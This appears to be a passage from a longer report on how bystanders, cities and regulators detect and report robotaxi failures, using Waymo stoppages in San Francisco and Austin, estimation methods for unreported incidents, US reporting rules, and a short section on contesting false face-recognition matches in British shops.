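Making observers more attentive improves their reports surprisingly little, because a hit rate of 50% can only double, while the false-alarm rate can fall a hundredfold. A campaign urging people to report anything unusual could even make the reports worse by raising both rates. Telling people which behaviour is normal, for example that Waymos edge forward before turning, would probably help more.

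Reports of blatant faults are much better because such faults rarely look like normal driving. There are many good reasons for a robotaxi to pause in traffic, but hardly any for it to drive the wrong way down a street.

The third row of the table shows the result if every report comes with a video and a reviewer accepts 90% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones. The reviewer would then reject about 95 of the 100 false reports, but also half a true one on average. Video would not help with the five faults that nobody noticed.

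The same arithmetic applies to systems that detect failures from people's faces. In the version of Bremers and colleagues' test with 90% precision, about half the frames were recorded after a failure, which implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 10%. If only one frame in 1,000 followed a failure, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

Real reports to a city are probably better than those in the first row, because few people bother to complain about a two-second hesitation. Austin received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos between July 2024 and March 2026, and classed 33.7% of them as safety issues, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). The others may still have been real faults, since a car can block a driveway without endangering anyone. Some of the complaints came from police, fire and ambulance staff.

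A low share of correct reports can be acceptable if missing a true one would be very harmful. Austin's ambulance crews respond to sleeping passengers because one might be having a heart attack, even though about 97% of these passengers don't need a hospital. But a commander there described the calls as "very resource-heavy". Waymo could hardly justify taking a car off the road for every report if only one in 20 were right, but it could easily check its recordings each time.

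In March 2026 a bystander in Austin filmed a Waymo stopped sideways across a road near the scene of a mass shooting, with an ambulance behind it trying to get past. The fault was obvious even without knowing why the car had stopped. Both Waymo and the ambulance service confirmed that the video showed the car blocking the ambulance, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

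Video is less decisive when it matters why the car stopped. A phone records roughly what the person holding it could see, and often only after the car has stopped. If the car stopped for a cyclist who was hidden from the pavement, the video will probably not show the cyclist either. Checking that the video is genuine would not solve this, but the car's own recordings might.

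## How many visible failures are reported

People who recognise a fault in the street often have reasons not to report it. They may assume somebody else has already called, or the fault may clear while they look for a number. They may not know which company or public body is responsible, or may doubt that a call would achieve anything. In San Francisco, for example, state agencies hold most of the power to regulate Waymo, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), so a resident might see little point in complaining to the city.

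Motor1 reports that the driver who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos sat through ten green lights before she called 911, even though a line of cars had formed behind her. Her video drew more than 4.3 million views. Far more people learned of the fault from the video than from her call, but hardly any of them could do anything about it.

A stall may have to become fairly serious before anyone reports it. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) quotes Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who founded iRobot, after a night of mass stalls in San Francisco. He guessed that drivers would go around a single stalled Waymo, but that several in a row look dangerous and "people decide to call 311", the non-emergency number for local problems in many US cities.

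### Bystanders in experiments and on street cameras

The idea that people leave it to others to act comes from experiments in the 1960s. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), each participant overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed nobody else could hear it, and others believed one or four unseen people were also listening. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener tried to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

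That is a large drop in each person's willingness to help, but a victim may need only one helper. If five listeners each had a 31% chance of helping and acted independently, the chance that at least one would help would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, which is almost the same as the chance with a single listener.

Groups did much worse when people could see each other doing nothing. In another of the pair's experiments, smoke came into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. When participants were alone, 75% reported it. When three participants sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups, according to the forum post *Bystander Apathy*. If each of the three had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, at least one would have done so 98% of the time. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* describes two explanations: people feel less responsible because they expect others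 to act, and they hesitate when those around them are passive or unsure.

Crowds in real streets do better, at least during conflicts. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed surveillance video of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by calming someone down, standing between the opponents or pulling an aggressor away. On average, 16 bystanders were present and almost four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

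These findings are compatible with the experiments, because a larger crowd can be more likely to produce a helper even if each person in it is less likely to act. A stalled robotaxi also needs only one caller, but 91% is far too high an estimate of how often someone reports a stall. In a fight, a person is visibly in danger, and bystanders can step in on the spot and see whether anyone else has. A driver behind a stalled car has to find out whom to call and, like the participants who overheard the seizure, cannot see whether anyone else has acted.

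Two earlier studies of assaults used police files. One found that bystanders intervened in 10.8% of cases, and the other found 73.8%. Philpot and colleagues suspect that such files leave out much of what bystanders do. A city's records of robotaxi complaints could have similar gaps.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker and wait for confirmation before proceeding. At about 5 p.m. requests rose sharply, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

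The company's count of stoppages and the city's count of reports are both public, which is unusual. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages, almost two per car. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, such as advice from a remote worker. More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself.

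People had to retrieve the remaining 64 cars. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 and first responders had moved two.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency counted only incidents with a specific location and treated multiple calls about the same event as one incident. It attributed 32 incidents to calls to 311, seven to 911, three to fire department leaders and three to bus and tram operators. These add up to 45, so some incidents probably came from more than one source.

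Dividing 42 by 1,593 gives a reporting rate of 2.6%. If only the 64 retrievals count as failures, the rate is 66%.

| Reports counted | Failures counted | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 incidents from all sources | 1,593 stoppages | 2.6% |
| 32 incidents reported through 311 | 1,593 stoppages | 2.0% |
| 42 incidents from all sources | 64 retrievals | 66% |
| 32 incidents reported through 311 | 64 retrievals | 50% |

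The 66% rate is based on the assumption that the 42 reports were about the 64 cars that people retrieved, but some callers probably reported cars that later drove on. Waymo also counted retrievals of cars parked out of the flow of traffic, and passers-by had little reason to report those. The true share of long obstructions that someone reported could therefore be higher or lower.

One problem with the 2.6% is that the city counted incidents and Waymo counted each car's stoppages separately. About a quarter of the city's 42 incidents involved several cars. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) published a photograph from that day of at least ten Waymos lined up on one street. If ten of the city's incidents involved five cars each and the other 32 involved one, the reports covered 82 stoppages, or 5.1% of the total.

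Many of the 1,593 stoppages may not have been faults. Waymo said the total included cars waiting at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. If only half were faults, and the reports covered 82 of them, the reporting rate would be about 10%. The taxi drivers say the total is too low because it leaves out stalls of less than two minutes, which can also cause long queues. They also cite online accounts of Waymos driving through dark intersections without stopping, a fault that a count of stoppages would not include.

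The two counts also cover slightly different hours, and Waymo did not publish the boundaries of its "affected area". Some of the city's reports came from its own staff, which makes the public's share look too high. But SFMTA left out complaints without a specific location and many incidents known only from the press and social media. Mission Local (2025) reported that many online videos showed Waymos holding up traffic that day.

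City staff also had more urgent work than writing reports. Seven of the 42 incidents involved Waymos blocking buses or trams, in one case for 41 minutes, but only three reports came from transit operators. Controllers told SFMTA about further cases that never entered the records. Waymo's records may have gaps too, because the company knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had documented at least four such incidents.

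None of these corrections seems large enough to change the basic result that nobody reported most of the stoppages to the city. If 50 people saw each stoppage, a rate of 2.6% would mean that about one witness in 1,900 reported it. For the 64 retrievals, a rate of 66% would mean about one in 47. The figure of 50 is an assumption, but the comparison suggests that people were much more willing to report a car that stayed put.

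It was also an unusual night. The city had advised residents to stay at home, so there were probably fewer witnesses than on a normal Saturday, and the power cut disrupted mobile networks. The 911 centre received 3,978 calls, compared with an average of 2,785, and people may have hesitated to add a complaint about a robotaxi. Even dispatchers struggled to reach Waymo, and one stayed on its hotline for 53 minutes. It is unclear whether people normally report a larger share of stoppages. There were six reports the previous Saturday, but the share cannot be calculated because Waymo has not published the total number of stoppages that day.

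The reports were of limited use as a warning. The first complaint reached 311 at about 2:30 p.m., according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell. Waymo says its remote staff began to receive far more requests than usual about two and a half hours later. But the city had received six complaints on an ordinary Saturday, so a single one would hardly stand out. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

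A better estimate would require the time, place and length of each stoppage. The city could then match reports to stoppages and see, for example, whether people are more likely to report a 30-minute stall than a three-minute one. Waymo treats the detailed data as confidential and said it had released its totals voluntarily. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Waymos stalled again in traffic lanes during the 4 July fireworks and that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked for more "operational transparency".

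Incident counts can also differ widely depending on who compiles them. The AI Incident Database's *Remote assistance and fleet management system* page lists the whole power cut as one incident with four reports. Waymo's count for the same event is 1,593.

### Estimating unreported incidents from overlapping lists

Operators rarely publish the total number of visible failures, so researchers often have to estimate the number of unreported cases from the reports themselves. One method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch are marked, the first batch probably contained about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

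Two lists of reports can take the place of the two catches. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents on each list and m is the number that appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In San Francisco, 311 calls supplied 32 incidents, and the other sources supplied 13. Together they make 45, three more than the 42 distinct incidents. If those three surplus mentions are incidents that reached the city both through 311 and through another source, then

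N = 32 × 13 / 3 ≈ 139

The 311 reports included three of the 13 incidents known from other sources, or 23%, so the 32 incidents from 311 would be about 23% of the total. About 97 incidents would be missing from both 311 and the other sources, making the overall reporting rate 30%.

This estimate is very sensitive to the overlap, which SFMTA did not describe. Some of the surplus could be incidents that both 911 callers and fire department leaders reported. If only two incidents appeared on both the 311 list and the combined list of other sources, the combined list would contain 12 distinct incidents and the estimate would rise to 192. If only one incident appeared on both, the estimate would be 352.

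Even 352 is far below 1,593. The method assumes that every incident has the same chance of getting onto a list, and that being on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. But a robotaxi that blocks a bus for 40 minutes is likely to appear on both lists, while one that stops for three minutes on a quiet street is unlikely to appear on either. The table shows the effect of this difference with invented numbers.

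| Type of stoppage | Actual number | Reported through 311 | Reported elsewhere | Reported both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long obstruction | 100 | 30 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Brief stall | 1,500 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Almost none |
| Total | 1,600 | 31.5 | 13.5 | 3.6 |

Within each row, the two kinds of report are independent. But the formula applied to the totals gives 31.5 × 13.5 / 3.6, or about 118, when the true number is 1,600. The method finds most of the long obstructions but almost none of the brief stalls, and repeating it would not change that. The estimate of 139 is therefore best treated as a rough guess at the number of incidents serious enough for somebody to report. It also counts incidents, some of which involved several cars, while Waymo counted stoppages.

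The estimate will also be too high if people who call 311 see no need to call 911, because the two lists will then overlap less than they would by chance. A city could reduce errors in both directions by making separate estimates for different kinds of incident, such as blocked buses and blocked driveways, but 42 incidents are too few for that.

### Estimating reporting rates from duplicate reports

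Repeat calls about the same incident provide information that is lost in a simple count. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses them to estimate how quickly residents report problems such as fallen trees.

Liu and colleagues prove that a city cannot tell from records without duplicate reports how many incidents went unreported. Ten recorded incidents could mean that ten happened and residents reported them all, or that 100 happened and residents reported a tenth. But if residents typically report each known incident five more times, they probably miss few similar ones.

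In the researchers' basic model, reports about an incident arrive at random at a constant average rate, λ (lambda), until somebody resolves it. Here the reporting rate is a number of reports per unit of time, not a share of incidents. Nobody at the city knows when the incident began, so the clock starts at the first report:

λ = later reports / time observed after the first report

Both quantities are totals over many incidents of the same type. λ excludes the first report of each incident because the city learns only of incidents that someone reports, so including it would overstate how active residents are.

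Suppose, with invented numbers, that three robotaxis stall and somebody reports each of them. After those first reports, the cars stay for another 30, 20 and 10 minutes, and the city receives two, one and no further reports. That is three later reports in 60 minutes, so λ is 0.05 per minute, and the average wait for a first report is 1/λ, or 20 minutes. The chance that anyone reports a stall lasting T minutes is

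1 − e^(−λT)

This gives about 10% for a two-minute stall, 39% for ten minutes and 86% for 40 minutes. The length of a stall could explain part of the difference between the 2.6% and 66% in San Francisco. To explain all of it, the 64 retrieved cars would need to have been stopped roughly 40 times as long as the average stoppage, so other factors probably mattered too, such as whether a car was blocking a bus.

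San Francisco's published figures do not allow this calculation because SFMTA merged the duplicates. This was sensible for counting incidents, since three calls about one car do not mean three stalled cars, but the method depends on the number and times of the repeat calls. A city could publish both the merged count and the original calls, with an anonymous code for each caller. Liu and colleagues used such codes to remove repeat reports by the same person, since people may report again out of impatience.

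The method works only if witnesses report independently. Passengers on a blocked bus may agree that one of them will call, which would make λ too low. A popular video could prompt dozens of calls and make it too high. The method also needs incidents that several strangers can come across, such as potholes or fallen trees, and does not easily handle private problems such as bedbugs in a flat. A false face match in a shop is similarly difficult because usually only the person stopped knows that the accusation is wrong, so there will be few independent duplicate reports to count.

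### Differences between neighbourhoods

Liu and colleagues analysed 223,416 requests about street trees that the public made to New York's parks department between 2017 and 2020. Residents reported the more dangerous problems much faster, but they took about twice as long to report similar problems in Queens as in Manhattan.

| Problem | Average wait for a report in Manhattan | Average wait for a report in Queens |
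|---|---|---|
| Hazard from a tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Damage to roots, sewers or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

These waits are estimates from the model, since nobody recorded when the problems began. The basic model did not fit the data perfectly, so the researchers had to allow for incidents that drew no repeat reports during the observation period. They estimated that these incidents made up about 66% of the total. They tested the method on storms, where the approximate time of the damage is known.

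The gaps were larger when the researchers compared smaller areas. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems at about three times the rate of residents in parts of Queens, even after the researchers adjusted for the type of problem and its severity. Reporting was faster in areas with more people, higher incomes, more graduates and a larger share of white residents. The differences by income and race remained after the researchers adjusted for population density, so the number of passers-by does not explain them, and the study does not establish their cause.

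Slow reporting added to slow repairs. The most dangerous problems typically took no more than two days from start to repair in Manhattan, but about 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported quickly but the city took a long time to act. The team also studied more than 900,000 reports about streets and water in Chicago. Residents there also reported urgent problems faster, and reporting varied widely between areas, but some of the links with income and race differed from New York's.

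If people report robotaxis the way they report trees, a map of complaints would make faults look more common in rich, dense neighbourhoods than they are. An operator that used the map to decide where to test its software could neglect the places where people complain least. Nobody has shown that reports about robotaxis follow this pattern, and there are reasons to doubt it. A fallen branch may lie in the street for days, which gives residents time to report it, while a robotaxi may block commuters who do not live nearby and drive away before a resident comes outside.

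Cities can partly correct for such differences without changing how residents behave. Liu and colleagues suggest that the parks department could send more inspectors to areas with low reporting rates and prioritize problems that have probably gone unreported for a long time. For robotaxis, a regulator could check the operator's logs or street cameras more often in those areas.

### Comparison with drug side effects

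Medicine has studied under-reporting for much longer. Health workers in many countries can report suspected side effects of drugs to a national or regional system. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). The studies found side effects through intensive data collection and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not been reported, and the middle half of the studies gave figures between 82% and 98%.

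The median of 6% reported by health workers is not far from San Francisco's 2.6%, even though health workers have medical training and an established place to send their reports. The similarity may partly be a coincidence, because the two figures measure very different events, but it makes a low rate for untrained passers-by much less surprising. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that an earlier review found a strong link between under-reporting and what professionals knew and thought about it. Better information might therefore help bystanders too, though a passer-by who reports only one robotaxi in a lifetime would be harder to train than a doctor.

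Serious side effects of drugs were reported somewhat more often than others, but most still went unreported. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% for serious side effects. Across 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%. Cities should therefore be cautious about assuming that residents will report most of the dangerous faults in robotaxis, even though residents of San Francisco seem to have reported many of the long obstructions there.

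A low reporting rate matters less when a fault keeps happening. If each stall independently has a 2.6% chance of being reported, a software fault that causes 100 stalls has a 93% chance of producing at least one report. The city would then know that the fault exists, but it could not tell from one report whether cars had stalled ten times or 100. A fault that causes a single stall has only a 2.6% chance of being reported. That stall could block an ambulance and still go unreported, although people may be more likely to report a serious stall.

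## Where a report can be sent and what happens to it

A witness to a stalled robotaxi in San Francisco can contact 911, the car's operator, the city's 311 line, two state agencies or NHTSA. A 911 dispatcher can send help within minutes but cannot change the car's software. NHTSA can make a company recall its whole fleet, but it does not clear intersections. Only the operator can both move the car and fix its software.

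### Emergency calls and Waymo's hotline

San Francisco and Austin both tell witnesses to call 911 if a driverless car is causing danger. The dispatcher needs to know where the car is and what is happening, and can then send police, firefighters or an ambulance. If the car has to move, the dispatcher or the crew at the scene calls the car's operator on a hotline for emergency services.

Waymo's hotline worked badly during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

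The average call took five minutes, and dispatchers made about one call every ten minutes. Even if a Waymo employee had been needed for the whole of each call, one person answering them would have been busy only half the time. The calls probably came in bursts, but the long waits still suggest that Waymo's staff were busy with something else. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a March 2026 hearing that a surge in requests for remote assistance had delayed its answers to the hotline.

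Some of the delays affected emergencies. An ambulance that set out at about 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's team would arrive, and the ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. At a fire near Grant Avenue, a dispatcher called at 5:43 about a Waymo blocking the whole street and was still on hold ten minutes later.

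The hotline failed on 8 June 2025 as well as during the power cut. Dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Since 1 July 2026, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has required robotaxi companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation, and the company must be able to move the car or let an official move it. Officials can also send an electronic message closing an area to driverless cars, which gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

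If Waymo had answered all 31 calls within 30 seconds, dispatchers would have waited less than 16 minutes in total. But a quick answer does not guarantee that the car will move soon. Three days after the rule took effect, Waymos stalled during the 4 July fireworks. San Francisco's mayor then asked the state for stricter rules for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

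The hotline is for emergency services, and the 30-second rule does not cover calls from the public. Bystanders have to use whatever contact the company offers. The City of Austin's information page, *Autonomous Vehicles*, links to a complaint form for Waymo and gives a rider-support email address for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. For Tesla, which also runs robotaxis in Austin, it lists only an address for journalists.

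Even passengers can struggle to reach customer support. Fortune (2025) reported that a man stuck in a Waymo during the power cut tried for about three minutes, then gave up and got out. A bystander would probably have given up sooner, since they could walk away.

### City complaint lines

San Francisco residents can report a fault that isn't an emergency by calling 311 or filling in an online form. The city asks when and where the incident happened, who was involved and which company owns the car. Someone who doesn't recognise the company can give the number plate or describe the vehicle. Residents can add photographs and videos, and they receive a number for tracking the case.

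The city has changed what it promises to do with these reports. An early version of its web page, City of San Francisco's *Report autonomous vehicle incidents*, said that staff would use the reports for data analysis and that "No immediate action will be taken". A later version, City of San Francisco's *Report autonomous vehicle feedback and incidents*, promised a review within five business days and said the reports would inform the city's dealings with companies and regulators.

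Under that promise, a report made on a Friday evening could wait until the following Friday. This would not help anyone stuck behind the car, but it would be fast enough to identify an intersection where robotaxis stall every weekend. The city could then raise the problem with Waymo or the state, but could not order Waymo to avoid the intersection.

Austin also takes reports through 311, under the option "Non-Emergency Vehicle Issues". Staff combine them with reports from other city departments and update a public dashboard every Monday. The city says it does not validate the reports and that it leaves out incidents known only from social media. The dashboard sorts incidents into types, such as blocking traffic or ignoring police directions, according to KVUE, a local television station. City staff pass the reports on to the companies. A member of Austin's Downtown Commission objected that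 the companies should talk to the public themselves.

Austin logged 73 complaints about robotaxis between July 2023 and December 2024, including 31 from police and fire officials, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis*. Nearly 30% were about near misses. One resident complained that the red rear lights of a parked Waymo shone through the bedroom blinds all night. A vehicle safety regulator would have little reason to deal with such a complaint, but a city can ask the company to park elsewhere.

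Waymo told Axios that it knew of every incident reported to the City of Austin. That is encouraging, but it does not show that Waymo changed anything in response. Texas law forbids cities to regulate driverless vehicles, so the city can only pass on complaints and ask for improvements.

### State regulators

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need, so it has much more power over them than a city does. Members of the public can send it an AV Incident Form, according to its web page *Report an Autonomous Vehicle Incident or Safety Concern*. On the page, the DMV tells people to leave out sensitive details such as their Social Security number, but it gives no response time.

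Under California's new regulations, the DMV may demand information from a company after receiving "a credible report" from a member of the public, or after finding one on "publicly accessible platforms", which presumably include social media. It can ask for video, the software version, the cause of the incident and every other incident of the same type. A resident's video of one car could therefore lead the DMV to find out how often the whole fleet had made the same mistake.

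The DMV does not have to make such a demand, and the rule does not entitle the resident to see the company's answer. But a company that fails to respond risks losing its permit. The DMV can also reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in each car, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. On 17 November 2026, for example, it ordered Waymo off California's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

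California's other robotaxi regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, holds the detailed stoppage data that Waymo treats as confidential. San Francisco has asked the commission to reject confidentiality claims for stoppages on public roads.

Texas opened its own complaint system on 2 June 2026, according to CDLLife's *Texas launches system for public complaints about driverless commercial vehicles* (2026). Five days earlier, the state began requiring driverless vehicle companies to hold an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. Anyone can check whether a company is authorised and submit a complaint on the same web page, according to San Saba News' *Texas begins enforcement of commercial automated vehicle requirements* (2026).

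According to TxDMV's *What is the source of your complaint?*, a complaint in Texas meets the standard only if the vehicle is a danger to the public and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. State law defines this roughly as an injury that kills, creates a substantial risk of death, or causes lasting disfigurement or impairment. The department says it is unlikely to act in lesser cases. If a complaint meets the standard, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's authorisation.

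A complaint must also include the time, date, location and something that identifies the vehicle, such as its number plate, or the department may close the case. Someone stuck behind a robotaxi can easily copy the plate, but this is harder for a driver who has just been cut off by a driverless truck on a motorway. Several companies run such trucks in Texas.

### NHTSA

A complaint to NHTSA can affect cars in every state. The agency has an Automated Vehicle Complaint Form and a telephone hotline, which English- and Spanish-speaking staff answer Monday to Friday from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern Time (5 a.m. to 5 p.m. in California). The San Francisco power cut was on a Saturday, so witnesses that evening could not have reached the hotline's staff until Monday.

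NHTSA removes personal details from a complaint and adds it to a public database, according to DORI Saves Lives' *#1 Complaints*. The agency may open an investigation if it receives several similar complaints about the same product, so a single report is unlikely to lead to action unless others later describe the same fault.

NVFC's *Help Improve Vehicle Safety with New NHTSA Reporting Form* describes a separate confidential form that police, firefighters, ambulance crews and 911 staff can use. These workers are likely to see more robotaxi faults than an ordinary resident.

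| Where to report | Details needed | Promised response | Publication | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 911 | Location and danger | Emergency help | Not routine | Send responders, who may move the car |
| Operator's public contact | Varies by company | Varies by company | Not routine | Move the car and change its software |
| San Francisco 311 | Time, place, people and vehicle involved | Review within five business days, in a later version of the page | Reporter can track the case | Raise the issue with the company or state |
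| Austin 311 | Description of the incident | Dashboard updated weekly | Yes, without validation | Pass the report on |
| California DMV | Description of the incident | None given | No commitment | Demand data, limit or suspend a permit |
| Texas DMV | Time, date, place and vehicle identification | None given | No commitment | Limit, suspend or revoke an authorisation |
| NHTSA | Description of the safety problem | None given | Yes, without personal details | Investigate and require a recall |

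A witness can report the same incident through several of these channels. If a robotaxi is blocking an ambulance, for example, it would make sense to call 911 at once and send a video to the DMV and NHTSA afterwards.

### Crashes that companies must report

Companies also have to report some incidents themselves. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires crash reports from companies that make or operate driverless vehicles or cars with driver-assistance systems that can steer and control speed. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains the current version of the order.

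A company has five days to report a driverless vehicle's crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. It has until the 15th of the following month to report a less serious crash if the expected property damage is more than $1,000. Below that amount, it still has to report damage if its vehicle was the only one involved or hit something, but not if another vehicle hit it.

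A witness can trigger a company's duty to report a crash, because the order applies as soon as the company has "notice" of the crash, which includes unverified allegations from the media or members of the public. If a bystander told Waymo on 1 June that one of its cars had hit a cyclist, Waymo would have to send NHTSA a report by 6 June, even if it had not yet confirmed the crash. If the bystander reported a $1,500 dent in a parked car instead, the deadline would be 15 July.

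Reports from the public matter most when a company does not monitor its own vehicles closely. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports urged NHTSA to make clear that a manufacturer able to receive data from its vehicles must use that ability to identify and report incidents. Otherwise, a company could avoid reporting some incidents by choosing not to check the data.

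NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports of driverless vehicle crashes a year and publishes the data every month, after removing personal and confidential business information. It also compares companies' reports with consumer complaints, police reports and news coverage to check that companies are reporting the crashes they should.

The order covers only physical impacts, so a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine, drives through a red light or narrowly misses a child need not appear in any federal crash report. Each of the 1,593 stoppages during the San Francisco power cut would have counted only if it led to a collision.

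Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted it to cover more types of incident. NHTSA replied that reporting near misses would increase the burden on companies, and that minor collisions were less likely to provide useful information. This argument is reasonable for minor collisions but weaker for near misses, which can reveal a dangerous fault before it injures anyone. Companies don't have to report near misses, so bystanders are one of the few outside sources of information about them. Near misses made up almost a third of Austin's early complaints.

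### California's additional rules

Until April 2026, California's own crash reports were an incomplete record of robotaxi collisions in the state, because companies had to report only those that happened during testing. Waymo said that most of its driving there was commercial. The San Francisco news site The Frisc compared Waymo's reports with known incidents and found that the company had told the DMV about hitting a raccoon and a vacuum cleaner, but not about a six-car crash in January 2025 that killed a man and his dog, or one the next month that injured a cyclist. It is unclear whether the robotaxis were at fault in either crash.

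The federal database included the cyclist's crash. San Francisco's injury database also included it but did not record the kind of car involved, so nobody could have found it there by searching for robotaxis. The Frisc also noted that the public might never have heard that a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat, if bystanders had not seen it happen.

Companies must now send the DMV the same crash reports they send NHTSA. If NHTSA cancels its order, California will continue to apply the June 2025 version. The state also requires quarterly reports on immobilised vehicles, which cover some incidents missing from federal data.

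| Event | Report to NHTSA | Report to the California DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi hits a cyclist | Within five days | Same report |
| Robotaxi hits a parked car and causes $300 of damage | By the 15th of the next month | Same report |
| Another car hits a stationary robotaxi and causes $300 of damage | None | None |
| Robotaxi narrowly misses a pedestrian | None | Probably none |
| Robotaxi is immobilised for 50 minutes | None | In a quarterly report |
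| Robotaxi runs a red light without hitting anything | None | If a police officer issues a notice |

The rule in the last row is also new. Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The officer records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer considers the driving dangerous and asks for a priority review.

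California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents the notices as a way to hold companies accountable for traffic violations. The rule does not set a fine, but the DMV can demand sensor data and video of the incident. A resident who films a robotaxi running a red light cannot issue a notice, and an officer who arrives five minutes later has not seen the violation. The resident can still send the video to the DMV.

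In 2024, California came close to giving residents a stronger role. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024), which Matt Haney of San Francisco introduced, would have let members of the public with direct evidence of an incident submit a report to the DMV. An early draft gave the DMV 30 days to decide whether the report was credible and tell the sender. The company would then have had 30 days to respond, and the DMV would have published the report and noted any dispute.

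The bill would also have required companies to report traffic violations, whether or not a police officer had seen them. Its April 2024 version added quarterly summaries of every unplanned stop of at least 90 seconds, including how long it lasted, what caused it, how it ended, and whether the car had blocked an emergency vehicle. With this data, San Francisco could have studied which stoppages residents report.

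Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to The Frisc, he wanted to give the DMV a chance to revise its own regulations. The new regulations include some of the bill's ideas, such as collecting data on immobilised cars, and let the DMV follow up credible reports from the public. They omit the draft's promise that a resident would get an answer within 30 days.

### A suspected false match in a shop

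A shopper who suspects a false face recognition match has no equivalent of 911 or 311 to call. Shop staff can correct an error fastest, by comparing the shopper with the watchlist picture. But they may already have decided that the match is right, and the shopper may not know that a camera was involved.

In Britain, the shopper can ask the shop and its supplier for a copy of the personal data they hold on them. Data protection law normally gives an organisation a month to reply. The request can cover what the system recorded, whether the shopper is on a watchlist, and who put them there. Some systems delete images quickly, so it is best to make the request the same day and ask the shop to keep its video. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to provide a way to complain about how they use personal data and to acknowledge complaints within 30 days.

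A supplier such as Facewatch is worth contacting as well as the shop, because it can correct an entry that several shops use. But people may have to send the supplier more personal data to prove who they are, as Warren Rajah did.

If the answers are unsatisfactory, the shopper can complain to the ICO. The ICO can examine records that the shopper cannot, order an organisation to change its practices, and issue fines, but it cannot award compensation. If the ICO gives no update or outcome within three months, the shopper can ask a tribunal to order it to progress the complaint, but the tribunal does not decide whether the face match was wrong.

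A court can award compensation, including for distress, but going to court takes money, time and evidence, and the shop and the supplier hold most of the evidence. Few people wrongly stopped in a shop would have a campaign group's support, as Shaun Thompson did.

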